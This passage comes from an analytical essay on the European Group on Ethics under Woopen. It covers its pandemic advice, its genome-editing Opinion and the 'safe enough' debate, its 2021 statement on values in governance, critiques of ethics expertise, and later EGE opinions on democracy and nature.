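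That danger was realistic. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France renewed its state of emergency six times, then moved several of the emergency powers into ordinary law in 2017. A sunset clause does not prevent this, although it forces a legislature to vote. The EU's COVID certificate, which travellers used to prove vaccination, recovery or a negative test, is a more encouraging case. Its regulation was due to expire after a year, and the EU extended it once before letting it lapse in June 2023, though the World Health Organization then took over the technology for other health documents.

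The European Group on Ethics asked governments to remove surveillance through phones, drones and cameras, and to destroy the data, as soon as the emergency ended or the intrusion was no longer proportionate. It did not call for a ban on tracking. It also told readers to be wary of claims that there were "no alternatives", and mentioned apps that gave people public health information without recording where they were. Those apps are a weak example because they did not trace contacts. The contact-tracing apps that several countries built a few weeks later are a better example, because they used Bluetooth signals between phones and did not record locations.

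The demand to destroy data is also hard to apply, because researchers may need records from a pandemic for years afterwards, and the Statement praises open data for speeding up research on the virus. The group seems to have meant surveillance data rather than medical records, but phone data on people's movements belong to both categories.

### Advice on the next pandemic

On 24 June 2020 the group published a joint statement with the Commission's seven chief scientific advisers and Peter Piot, the virologist who was advising Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on COVID-19. It covers how experts should advise governments when much is uncertain. The European Commission's *Joint statement on scientific advice to European policy makers* (2020) calls for advice from several disciplines and for early and frequent contact with policymakers. It also calls for experts to separate what they know,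 what they do not know and what they cannot know. Its examples are face masks, the spread of the virus by children and how much protection a vaccine might give.

The advisers also wanted a clear distinction between giving advice, making decisions and carrying them out. This matters because a minister who claims to be "following the science" can avoid responsibility for a choice that also depends on values. For example, scientists can estimate how many infections a school closure prevents, but deciding whether that justifies the lost schooling is a value judgment.

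In the joint statement, the advisers announced two further texts. The first was Opinion 31, on pandemic preparedness and management, which they issued in November 2020. In it, they treated fundamental rights and social justice as part of preparing for a pandemic and proposed, among other things, a standing EU advisory body on health threats. The Commission proposed such a committee the same month, and the proposal became law in 2022. The timing suggests that the advisers and the Commission had been developing the idea in parallel. The second text was to cover crises in general, but it appeared only in 2022, after Woopen's time as chair, as separate texts from the scientific advisers and the next EGE.

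### Genome editing and the question of "safe enough"

Genome editing means changing an organism's DNA at chosen places. In 2018 Moedas asked the group for advice on both "the bigger picture" and specific concerns. Late that year, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. The group published its answer, *Ethics of Genome Editing*, as Opinion 32 on 19 March 2021.

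Woopen was one of four rapporteurs for the Opinion's core chapters, alongside Anne Cambon-Thomsen, Julian Kinderlerer and Barbara Prainsack. Her part in drafting it is therefore documented, unlike any part she had in drafting the AI Statement. She also co-wrote a 2018 article on building a global observatory for genome editing, and the Opinion advises the Commission to work with such an observatory. But the text doesn't identify which passages she wrote.

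The Opinion's best-known argument is that the debate should not be framed around the question "how safe is safe enough?" Research Professional News put this argument in a headline, *Discussions on genetic technologies must go beyond questions of safety*. The group gave three reasons. First, which risks people should accept depends on the benefits and on who receives them, so no level of safety is enough in itself. Second, safety can crowd out every other concern, as the group thought security had done in debates about surveillance. Third, once a technique counts as safe, people may assume that they ought to use it, without asking whether it is necessary or acceptable.

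For example, even if an edit that made children taller were perfectly safe, rich parents could use it to buy an advantage for their children, and if everybody bought it, nobody would gain. A regulator who looked only at medical safety would miss both problems. Safety is still a useful test, because people who disagree about human nature or the value of equality can often agree on it. The group wanted public debate to settle the wider questions, but debate may leave people as divided as before, and officials would still have to decide.

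The group asked the Commission to join a global mechanism to prevent premature clinical use of heritable human genome editing, which changes the DNA that children inherit. It said any later use should be limited to serious diseases that doctors cannot otherwise prevent or treat. It also proposed a European platform for debate, a public registry of research on heritable editing and safeguards against enhancement. For somatic editing, which affects only the patient, it asked for fair access to trials and approved treatments.

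The group went further in its general recommendations, writing that nobody should apply genome editing without "a general agreement resulting from informed global dialogue". This makes sense for heritable editing, but taken literally, it would also have blocked Casgevy, a somatic treatment for sickle cell disease that the EU approved in 2024 without such an agreement. The group can hardly have intended this, given its recommendation on access.

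For animals, the group started from the "3Rs" of animal research: replace animals, reduce their number and refine experiments to cause less suffering. For monkeys and apes it added a fourth, "recourse to alternative strategies". Funders could, for example, require researchers to spend part of their budget on finding other methods. The group would accept experiments on these animals only if they could prevent serious human suffering that nothing else could relieve, and if researchers took account of what scientists know about the animals' physical, mental and emotional lives. It also wanted limits on edits that give animals human characteristics, and ethical oversight of edits that take away their natural abilities. It asked for protection of edited farm animals' welfare and a wider rethinking of industrial farming.

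The recommendations on plants are more permissive. The group wanted "light touch" regulation where an edit only silences a gene, could have occurred naturally or uses genes from plants that can interbreed. Plants with genes from unrelated organisms, or with multiple changes, would need detailed evaluation and field tests. Traceability and labelling would be required only for changes that could not have happened naturally. Part of the group's concern was for small companies and research centres, which can least afford risk assessments. It also asked regulators to weigh the effects on ecosystems, land use and food security, and the drawbacks of continuing with present farming methods.

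The group considered gene drives separately. A gene drive makes nearly all offspring inherit a gene that would normally have a 50% chance of being passed on, so the gene can spread through a whole population of mosquitoes. The group wanted people to try other measures first, monitor any release and keep a stock of unmodified organisms in case something went wrong.

Reactions to the plant chapter were divided. In *European Group on Ethics recommends a differentiated approach* (2021), the seed industry body Euroseeds welcomed the separate discussion of crops. Writing for the campaign group GMWatch, Robinson and Matthews (2021) attacked the Opinion in *European Group on Ethics presents biased and inaccurate report* as scientifically inaccurate and "skewed by anti-regulatory agenda". The charge of an agenda goes too far, since the European Group also asked for oversight of do-it-yourself editing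 kits and for companies to identify how their new varieties affect biodiversity.

A better criticism is that the plant rules do not fit well with the rest of the Opinion. The group called naturalness "an ambiguous notion", then based how strictly to regulate a plant on whether its changes could have occurred naturally. It also wanted regulation in proportion to risk, which is close to asking whether a plant is safe enough. The group could reply that "natural" here has a narrow technical meaning, and that its wider assessment of costs and benefits would also apply. Even so, whether a mutation could occur naturally is at best a rough guide to risk, since natural mutations can be harmful and artificial ones can be harmless. EU negotiators nevertheless agreed on a similar test in December 2025, when they decided to exempt plants from most of the rules on genetically modified organisms if their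 edits could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding.

### Whether the group had a common method

On all three subjects, the group began by questioning how others had framed the problem. It doubted that workers' skills were the main issue in the labour market, that governments had "no alternatives" in the pandemic, and that safety was the only test for genome editing. Each time it moved the discussion towards institutions, the distribution of benefits and harms, and who gets to decide. This is useful when a narrow question leaves out an important choice, as "is it safe enough?" leaves out whether to pursue enhancement at all. It is less useful to an official who already knows that the issue is complicated and needs to know what to do next.

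The group sometimes went beyond widening the question and set criteria that an official could apply to a particular case. Both its rules for hiring software and its conditions for emergency measures include necessity and proportionality. These criteria suit cases where an employer or a government restricts somebody's rights for a stated purpose. On heritable genome editing, where people disagree about the purpose itself, the group mostly asked for a "wide-ranging and inclusive societal debate", as Capacity4dev's *Genome editing* (2021) summarises it.

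The group also treated economic effects differently from text to text. The pandemic Statement ranks health above economic interests, while the advice on crops weighs benefits against harms and counts economic effects among them. Time may partly explain the difference, since the group wrote the Statement in a week and worked on genome editing for more than two years. The difference may also reflect which members did the drafting, but the published texts do not show how much each rapporteur shaped the method.

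## What role did the 2021 statement give ethics in government?

In its last published text, *Values for the Future: The Role of Ethics in European and Global Governance* (9 June 2021), Woopen's group argued that governments should recognise the values behind their decisions and involve far more people in choosing them. The group had already asked for public debate on AI and genome editing, and this Statement extended the argument beyond particular technologies. TU Delft reports that van den Hoven was again the rapporteur, so the argument is no more Woopen's own than that of the AI Statement. But she had made a related point in her 2019 letter to Juncker, when she objected to respecting values only as long as they do not hinder progress.

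### What the group thought had gone wrong

LINO's *Values for the Future* (2021), a notice from the Research Council of Lithuania's Brussels office, describes a problem that includes climate change and the pandemic but is mainly political: democratic backsliding, authoritarian shifts and populism, "even at the heart of the European project itself". Backsliding usually means that an elected government weakens the courts, the press or its rivals. The notice names no countries, but readers in 2021 would have thought of Hungary and Poland, which both faced proceedings under Article 7 of the EU Treaty for putting the Union's values at risk.

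The notice also blames "problematic use of social media" for making these trends worse. This wording is odd for a group that said in 2018 that people should consider the design decisions behind a driverless car's predicament. The word "use" draws attention to the people who post, even though companies decide what their feeds promote. Later evidence on feeds is mixed. Around the 2020 US election, researchers showed thousands of Facebook and Instagram users their feeds in chronological order for three months, and the users' political attitudes hardly changed. That experiment tested only one feature for a short time, so social media may still do harm in other ways.

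### From hidden values to public deliberation

The argument starts from the claim that values shape every human intervention in the world, "whether consciously or unconsciously, explicitly or implicitly", as the Research Council of Lithuania summarises it. Suppose a government is considering a dyke that costs 30 million euros and will prevent 100 million euros of flood damage in 50 years. Officials discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. The benefit is worth about 61 million euros today at 1%, so they should build the dyke, but only about 9 million at 5%, so they should not. The right percentage depends partly on expected economic growth, which economists can try to estimate, and partly on how much people today owe to those who will live behind the dyke. An official who copies the percentage from a manual has taken a position on that obligation, perhaps without noticing.

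So the first claim is plausible, but it is very broad, because values also shape trivial decisions that need no inquiry. We can't infer from it how often hidden values change important decisions, which is what matters.

The group concluded that ethics matters to government and should be "more ambitious and proactive". This follows if "ethics" means thinking carefully about values, but not if it means more work for ethicists, since the finance ministry could publish its reasons for choosing 1% or 5% without asking an ethicist. Ethicists can help by spotting assumptions and inconsistencies, which is a reason to consult them but not to let them choose the percentage.

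In 1980 David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, which is also when people know least about its effects. Proactive ethical advice comes early, so it is more useful but also more likely to be wrong. That seems a good reason to give advice early and revise it later, rather than to wait.

The group's last and most ambitious step was to suggest that societies can secure a future that is shared, equal and sustainable only through "a profoundly inclusive deliberation on values". Inclusion probably helps with the first two, because people who are absent from a discussion cannot easily correct what others assume about them. But deliberation cannot ensure any of the three. The people who will live behind the dyke in 50 years cannot all attend, and those who attend may prefer lower taxes to maintaining it. "Only" is also too strong, since courts and ordinary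 elections have made societies more equal too.

A more modest argument would be that people have a claim to a say in decisions that impose risks on them, whether or not their participation improves the result. This fits the close links the group saw between ethics and participatory government, and it doesn't depend on better results, which no procedure can guarantee.

### Ethics, law and fundamental rights

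The statement's opening, as reproduced by LINO, lists fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law, ethics and values as the foundations of the European project and says they give legitimacy to the solutions Europe develops. Article 2 of the EU Treaty already names most of these as the Union's values, but not ethics. So the group was claiming a place for ethics beside the law, not only on questions the law doesn't cover.

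Even if the treaty already settles Europe's values, it probably leaves their meaning and priority open to deliberation. For example, it commits governments to both freedom and equality but does not specify which should give way when the two conflict.

Conflicts between participation and rights are harder to resolve. Six days after the Statement appeared, Hungary's parliament banned showing minors content that "promotes" homosexuality, and the government defended the law as protecting children and the rights of parents. It put related questions to a referendum in April 2022, which failed because too few people cast valid votes. The Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice over the law. Even a valid referendum would not have made the law compatible with fundamental rights, which exist partly to protect minorities from majorities. The group could fairly reply that a referendum in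 which the government campaigns for one answer is not inclusive deliberation, but then somebody has to judge which deliberations count, and in the EU that would often be a court.

Lawyers on ethics bodies face a similar problem. Four law professors with experience of such bodies, including EGE member Thérèse Murphy, argue that the way these groups frame academic legal expertise "requires ongoing negotiation" (Donnelly, Farrell and colleagues, 2025). A lawyer in the group may be there to report what the law requires or to argue about what it should require.

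### The case against ethics experts

In her 2021 chapter *Ethics as a tool of value denial in the EU's governance*, the Geneva-based political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet argues that the Commission uses ethics experts to keep disputes about values out of politics. In her account, experts make a dispute look technical by applying methods they present as objective and universal. They also insulate policy from the public, she argues, because officials can consult a varied group of specialists and then say they have consulted widely.

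Her evidence comes from official documents and interviews with officials about EU nanotechnology policy between about 2000 and 2009. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre. After the United States announced a large research programme in 2000, the Commission's research department wanted Europe to catch up. Green politicians and campaign groups called for a moratorium on some uses, and Britain's Royal Society concluded in 2004 that regulators should treat nanoparticles as new substances. The Commission preferred to rely on existing rules. Its officials also remembered the protests against genetically modified food in the 1990s, and one told her that he was hired "to prevent another GM story".

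Commission President José Manuel Barroso asked the EGE for an Opinion on nanomedicine, which it issued in 2007. The group proposed better testing within existing structures and no new regulatory structures. To address the ethical questions, it recommended a Commission-funded network on nanotechnology ethics that would bring ethicists and nanotechnologists together. In 2008 the Commission concluded that existing law largely covered the risks. An adviser in the President's policy bureau described the approach to public concerns as "not to counter them, but to pre-empt and incorporate them".

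This is good evidence of what officials wanted but weaker evidence that the EGE gave it to them, because Littoz-Monnet describes the opposition as moderate, and it might have faded anyway. The dispute also remained political. In April 2009 the European Parliament rejected the Commission's view that existing law was sufficient, and the EU later required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials in ingredient lists.

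Her other work covers similar cases. In *Bioethical Expertise and Government*, Preston summarises her earlier article on the dispute over EU funding for embryonic stem cell research in the early 2000s, in which the Commission turned to the EGE after the debate reached a stalemate. Her 2020 book, *Governing through Expertise*, has chapters on stem cells, nanoparticles and the tracking of people's behaviour. According to a summary by the Geneva Graduate Institute, experts also practise "calibration", restraining themselves so that their advice suits the policy debate.

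None of this is direct evidence about Woopen's group. The chapter mentions gene editing and AI in one sentence, as newer subjects on which the Commission had consulted ethics experts. It also places the EGE in the Commission's political strategy centre, but Woopen's group was actually attached to the research department. This makes Littoz-Monnet's worry more serious, because that department had promoted nanotechnology in her main case.

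Her account of the experts' method only partly fits Woopen's group. She traces the method to principlism, an American approach that judges medical and scientific questions by a few general principles, such as respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The EGE's 2018 Statement on AI also uses a list of principles, but several of them, such as democracy and solidarity, are openly political. Such a list hides less of a dispute about values, although it can still make the disagreement look smaller than it is.

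### Does the call for participation answer her?

The Statement is a good answer to the first charge, that experts make disputes look technical. If values shape every intervention, no question can easily be treated as merely technical. The EGE had also begun to apply this idea. In 2007 it treated the safety of nanomedicine as a matter of risk assessment, separate from ethics, but in its Opinion on genome editing, three months before the Statement, it refused to let safety frame the debate at all.

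The charge of insulation is harder to answer. Fifteen specialists wrote the call for inclusive deliberation, and their own discussions were confidential. Because they issued it as a Statement, they did not have to discuss it at a public round table. The call can still be sincere, since an expert can consistently argue that experts should have less influence, but it leaves the practice that Littoz-Monnet criticises largely unchanged.

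She proposes a more specific remedy, in which the people most directly affected by a technology take part, including consumers, patients, factory workers and the engineers who make the new products. The Research Council of Lithuania's summary of the Statement mentions inclusive deliberation but no participants, forum or budget, nor what the Commission should do if people reach a conclusion it dislikes. Without guidance on that last point, officials could use a citizens' meeting much as she thinks they use ethicists.

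The EU was already trying something similar. The Conference on the Future of Europe had opened a month before the Statement and included four panels of about 200 randomly chosen citizens each. Steuer and Organ, in *Reductionism and holism in European Union “value talk”*, observed the panel on democracy, values and the rule of law first-hand to see how its participants invoked and discussed EU values. The panel recommended, among other things, that the EU should be able to withhold money over any breach of the rule of law, not only those that affect its budget. This was a clear position on a disputed question, so ordinary people can evidently deliberate about values and reach a conclusion. But the panel could only make recommendations, and changing the rule was up to the EU's institutions.

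Choosing people by lot also differs from inviting those most affected. A random panel of 200 Europeans would probably include nobody with sickle cell disease, so a debate on genome editing would need to invite patients separately. It would also need scientists to explain what an edit can do, so experts would still have a role when the public participates, though a different one.

### How the Commission and the next group took it up

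The group delivered the Statement to Commission President von der Leyen. Five days after publication, the European Commission announced it in a newsletter, *What's new on the EC's Research and Innovation website* (2021), repeating the group's main points without saying what it would do about them. In November the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2021) published a policymaker's guide to values and identities and called for EU policy to consider them systematically. The guide is broadly in line with the Statement, but this does not show that the Statement led to it.

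The Commission had described the group's role in similar terms before the Statement. Frischhut quotes its February 2021 call for new members, which refers to the EGE's "crucial role in the embedding of ethics in EU policies". The Statement quotes von der Leyen's view that democracy is a matter of "legitimacy and trust". When she later asked the next group for advice on democracy, she may have been following her own priorities as much as the Statement.

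That group, under Prainsack, continued the argument almost at once. According to the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Values in times of crisis* (2022), the group's 2022 Statement on crisis management holds that values influence how people frame a crisis and which instruments they choose to address it. This applies the first step of the 2021 argument to crisis management. The continuity is not surprising, because Prainsack, van den Hoven and the new vice-chair, Nils-Eric Sahlin, had all belonged to Woopen's group.

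On 21 June 2023, Prainsack handed the Opinion that von der Leyen had requested to Dubravka Šuica, the Commission Vice-President for democracy, according to the University of Vienna's *Chair of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*. The first recommendation in the European Group on Ethics' Opinion, *Democracy in the digital age*, is to adopt a wider understanding of democracy. The Opinion also covers public education, partnerships between governments and companies, and the ethics of measures against "infodemics" (floods of information, much of it false). It discusses digital technology in far more detail than the 2021 Statement's opening remark about social media.

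Šuica then asked for a follow-up, which the group published on 5 June 2024, the day before the European elections began. ERA Portal Austria's *Ethics Group issues new Statement on defending democracy and its values* (2024) explains that the group did not want to limit democracy to elections. The recommendations in the European Group on Ethics' *Defending democracy in Europe* (2024) make inclusive deliberation more concrete. They include supporting non-commercial platforms where citizens can deliberate about European decisions and encouraging grass-roots associations that solve local problems, either of which the Commission could fund.

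In its 2024 text, the group also showed less trust in law. In 2021 it had listed the rule of law among Europe's foundations. In 2024 it warned that authoritarian leaders may hollow out the law and use it for their own purposes. It recommended "resisting this", a much vaguer proposal than funding a platform.

In 2026 the group, now with 11 members, applied the same thinking to the environment. In February it published an Opinion on structural inequities in the green transition, according to EU Reporter's *European Group on Ethics publishes opinion on how a just green transition* (2026). It published another, *Valuing Nature*, on 3 June. Its premise, according to the University of Zurich's *How much do we value nature*, is that how we value nature shapes which ecological harms we treat as acceptable. Van den Hoven, the rapporteur in 2021, also contributed to this Opinion, according to Delft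 Design for Values' *New EGE Opinion on Valuing Nature*.

ERA Portal Austria's *Experts urge EU to put ecological sustainability at heart of policymaking* (2026) reports that one of the group's main recommendations was for the EU to establish a legal right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights already requires the EU to build environmental protection into its policies, but it gives individuals no such right. If people could enforce the new right in court, it would protect sustainability even when a public deliberation favoured a less sustainable policy.
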